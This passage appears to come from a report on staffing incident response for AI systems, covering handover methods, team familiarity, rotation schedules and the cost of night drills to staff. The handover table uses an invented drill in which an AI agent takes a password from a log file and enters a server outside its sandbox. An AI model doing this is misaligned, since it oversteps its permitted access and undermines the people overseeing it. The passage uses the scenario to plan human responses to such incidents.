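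The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would end the requirement for annual reports on how plants manage fatigue. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it would also let plants use other controls for up to 60 days when outside conditions force staff to stay on site.

### Handing over an incident

Limits on working hours mean that responders sometimes have to leave before an incident is over. The next crew then depends on the information the departing responders pass on.

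Starmer (2014) led a study of I-PASS, a handover method, at nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. Trainee doctors attended a two-hour workshop and a one-hour role-play, and senior doctors watched their handovers and gave feedback.

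The researchers compared six months before the programme with the same calendar months after it, covering 10,740 admissions. Nurses looked for possible errors, and two doctors classified them without knowing which period each case came from.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable injuries from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable injuries from care | 3.0 | 2.8 |

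Errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable injuries by 30 per cent. Handovers still took roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no control group, so other changes may have contributed to the fall in errors. The rate of unpreventable injuries barely changed, which makes a general change in patients or record-keeping less likely. But although handovers improved at all nine sites, errors didn't fall significantly at three of them. The hospitals also introduced all parts of the programme at once, so nobody can tell which part helped most.

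The method needs little adaptation for an AI incident. If the invented alert had been real, the commander might have handed over at 05:00 like this:

| Part of I-PASS | What the commander passes on |
|---|---|
| Severity | One agent contained at 03:52; other copies unchecked |
| Summary | The agent found a password in a log file and entered a server outside its sandbox |
| Action list | Reach the researcher, replace the password and save the logs |
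| Contingency plan | If another copy does the same, cut off tools for every copy |
| Synthesis | The new commander repeats the plan and asks questions |

A drill could include replacing the commander halfway through. Evaluators would then see whether the new commander knows which copies nobody has checked.

### Familiar teams and indispensable experts

Handover should also be easier between people who know each other. Huckman, Staats and Upton studied software teams in India in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (2009). Based on their research, *Studying the Performance of Fluid Teams*, in strategy+business, advises forming teams of people who have worked together before and giving managers roles they know.

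*Unpacking Team Familiarity* examined three years of projects at a large Indian software company. Teams benefited significantly more when members had previously worked together in the same place than when they had done so from different places. But managers may keep successful teams together, which would make familiarity look more useful than it is.

A rotation schedule can unintentionally keep responders from becoming familiar with one another. Suppose that seven engineers, eight commanders and nine analysts each take weekly turns in their own role, always in the same order. The same three people would be on duty together only once every 504 weeks, or almost ten years. With eight people in each role, the same crew would serve together every eight weeks. Eight drills, one for each crew, would then give all 24 people practice with their usual colleagues.

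Fixed crews can develop habits that other crews don't understand, and one resignation breaks up a practised team. Occasionally swapping one member between crews would spread knowledge and make a departure less disruptive.

Staff turnover also puts more pressure on those who stay. If two people leave a rotation of eight, the other six are on call every sixth week instead of every eighth until the replacements are ready, which at Google usually takes three to nine months.

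The most vulnerable arrangement may be an unscheduled one, in which every crew calls the same researcher when a model behaves strangely. That researcher is in effect on call all year. A company can detect this dependence by counting how often responders call each person during incidents and drills. It can then train a second expert and, as Google does, exclude the first from some drills.

### Four schedules compared

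The comparison below assumes that a follow-the-sun rotation has three sites, each covering eight hours of its own daytime, and that a dedicated night shift works 12 hours.

| Schedule | Effect on sleep | Opportunity to practise | Handovers a week | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly on-call | Any night alert wakes someone | Only in a person's own duty weeks | 1 | Responders may start half-asleep |
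| Follow-the-sun | Staff sleep at normal hours | Each site can drill in daylight | 21 | The right expert may be asleep at another site |
| Fixed duty teams | Same as weekly on-call | The whole crew practises together | 1 | A departure breaks up the crew |
| Dedicated night shift | Staff are awake but must sleep by day | Staff can drill at 3 a.m. during paid hours | 14 | Staff may lose touch with daytime colleagues |

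Follow-the-sun teams cover weekday nights, but every site still has weekends to cover, which make up 29 per cent of the week. During OpenAI's weekend alerts in 2026, a team spread over several time zones would have had someone awake, but not necessarily its usual weekday staff.

A dedicated night shift is expensive. Keeping two people on duty for 12 hours every night takes 168 hours of work a week, so at 40 hours each the company needs at least five people, before allowing for holidays and illness. Kovac and colleagues also warn that working at night can cause sleep loss and disrupt the body clock.

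A large developer could combine two of these schedules. Each night, one person with the authority to pause any agent would stay awake while specialists slept at home on call. The specialists would then have time to wake up properly before making the harder decisions. Kovac and colleagues similarly suggest staggering sleep so that someone is always awake for critical tasks.

### The cost of off-hours drills to staff

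A night drill on Sunday could weaken the response to a real incident on Monday, because lost sleep makes sleep inertia worse. The drill in the invented example woke at least five people, some of whom would still have been on call the next night.

Frequent disruption might also make people leave. *Effects of active on-call hours on physicians' turnover intentions and well-being* (Heponiemi, 2008) found that Finnish doctors who worked more than 40 active on-call hours a month reported more distress than those who were never on call. Only those who also had at least two risk factors, such as smoking or heavy drinking, were more inclined to leave.

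*On-call work and physicians' turnover intention* (Heponiemi, Presseau and Elovainio, 2016) reports a survey of 3,324 Finnish doctors. Those most inclined to leave were on call and had demanding jobs with little control over their work.

Both surveys recorded intentions, and neither shows that on-call duty caused them. The surveys also cover on-call work in general, which takes up far more nights than drills do. If eight people take weekly turns, each is on call for about 45 nights a year, and a yearly night drill for each person would affect only one of those nights.

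Companies can reduce the harm further with compensatory rest, but its timing matters. Ziebertz and colleagues found no significant difference in fatigue between workers who received money for on-call duty and those who received free time, although their survey didn't establish whether the free time came straight after the duty. In *On-Call Duty Effects on Sleep-State Physiological Stability in Male Medical Interns*, stable sleep fell from 28 per cent of the night to 15 per cent when 13 interns were on call, then recovered to 24 per cent the following night. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that one undisturbed night can undo much of the damage.

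After a night drill, the company should give responders the next morning off and have someone else take their on-call duty the following night. Planners need to arrange the replacement before the drill, without telling the responders why.
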